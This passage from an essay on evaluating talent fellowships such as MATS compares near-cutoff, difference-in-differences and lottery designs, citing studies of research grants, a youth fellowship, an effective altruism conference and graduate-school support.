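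A study of applicants near the cutoff is useful for deciding whether a programme with 60 places should expand to 70, but much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. However, if selectors are as bad at spotting future stars as Chan's data suggest, some of the stars will be among the borderline fellows, and evaluators will learn more about the rest of the cohort from the result than they would if selectors were usually right.

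### Comparisons in other fields

The best example of the method is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), a study of recent PhD graduates in the Netherlands who applied for a €250,000 grant. Committees ranked the applicants and funded those above a strict cutoff, so the researchers could compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

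| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, larger grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won it | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly in later funding, so winning that grant seems to have caused the gap.

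Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied again, though they hadn't left academia or moved abroad in greater numbers. Among those who did apply again, about 44% of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the earlier losers. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost nothing and which fellowships could also do.

The grant had no visible effect on research, as publications, citations and h-index didn't jump at the funding cutoff. So an early-career grant can change who becomes a professor without measurably improving anyone's work. A fellowship could do the same by giving people confidence and a line on their CV, in which case a higher placement rate among fellows than among near misses wouldn't prove that the fellows had become better researchers. But fellowships also offer a mentor, so they have more ways to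 improve someone's research than a grant does.

The Dutch effect may be unusually large. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a replication with more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in four countries. Among all applicants, 26% of those who won early funding later won more, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that might be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore came from selection. A fellowship that compared its alumni with everyone it had rejected could overstate its effect just as much.

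Most of the funders in that study had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated one from the review scores and compared the applications closest to it. MATS could do the same. Among applicants who later reapplied, narrow losers had been cited more in the meantime than narrow winners. RoRI thinks the more likely reason is that people who lose mostly reapply if their research is going well, not that failure made them stronger. Fellowship evaluators could likewise mistake selection for an effect of rejection if they followed only the near misses who stayed in touch.

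A comparison much closer to alignment fellowships comes from Leaf, which helps talented students, mostly aged 16 or 17, think about how they can do the most good. In 2023 it ran a residential fellowship that drew 755 applications, and three months later it compared the people it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* calls the results "disappointing". Leaf found some evidence of positive changes, but not enough to seem worth the cost, and it stopped giving priority to residential programmes. It hasn't published the numbers, and three months is a short time for a programme to change a teenager's career.

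The study was useful because it led Leaf to move towards online courses, which cost about £250 for each student who finished at the highest level of engagement. Leaf has judged these courses mainly by what students report about their own plans, along with application numbers and ratings, so it isn't clear that the courses would do better if tested the same way.

A study of a conference shows how hard it is to interpret a null result. EAGx conferences bring together people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024), who helped organise the 2023 conference in Australia, surveyed attendees before it and six months later. They put the same questions to people on the mailing list who hadn't attended. They then subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees, a difference-in-differences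 design that doesn't use an admission cutoff.

Of 20 measures, only donations changed significantly. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe this result. Most of the difference disappears without the three largest donors, and some people may have made their annual donation before the first survey.

The other 19 measures, such as how often people read about effective altruism or applied for jobs in it, showed no significant difference. But only 78 people answered both surveys. Another researcher calculated that a study of this size would have about a 23% chance of detecting an average change of 0.2 points on one of the scales, and that raising the chance to 80% would take around 200 people in each group. The groups also differed from the start. Attendees knew about 13 people in the movement well enough to ask a favour, while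 non-attendees knew about five.

The conference's central organisers replied that most of its value probably comes from a few people who find a job or a collaborator, which averages would miss. That is plausible, and many alignment programmes could say the same about a disappointing study. But this reply could excuse any result unless the programmes say in advance how many such people they expect and then look for them. The study did at least show that a comparison can be cheap, since the whole evaluation cost roughly A$10,000, including the organisers' time.

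Support for talented people can have large effects. In a randomised trial, Adhar, Odhiambo and Poensgen (2026) offered mentoring and help with application costs to some high-achieving African candidates for graduate school. Enrolment in Europe or North America was 16% in the control group and nearly twice that among those offered support. Many of these candidates couldn't easily afford to apply, whereas a typical MATS applicant has already found the field and can apply for free. The trial is therefore better evidence for helping people who face a specific obstacle than for fellowships in general.

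### Drawing lots for the last places

A lottery would remove most of the doubts about cutoffs and trends, because chance alone would separate the two groups. The commenter who proposed one for MATS admitted that it would be hard on the best applicant if they lost. Another replied that the ranking among good applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery with clear rules might be fairer than pretending that it isn't. Programmes could give the losers a certificate saying they had qualified.

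Some research funders already draw lots among borderline applications. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest that organisers of large conferences could do something similar by choosing about 60 borderline applicants and admitting a random half. The strongest applicants would still be admitted, but the result would again apply only to borderline applicants.

MATS could partly meet Kidd's objection by letting mentors who can't decide between two applicants for the last place in a stream name both, then tossing a coin. Nobody would have to supervise a person they didn't want, and mentors with a clear favourite could opt out. If 40 mentors agreed in each round, three rounds a year would produce 120 pairs, enough to detect a gap of about 17 points. Reaching 300 pairs would take two and a half years, plus another 18 months for the last group's careers to develop. On Kidd's timelines, that may be too late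 to change much. Applicants who narrowly missed a place in 2023 and 2024 are already far enough into their careers for somebody to check what they went on to do.
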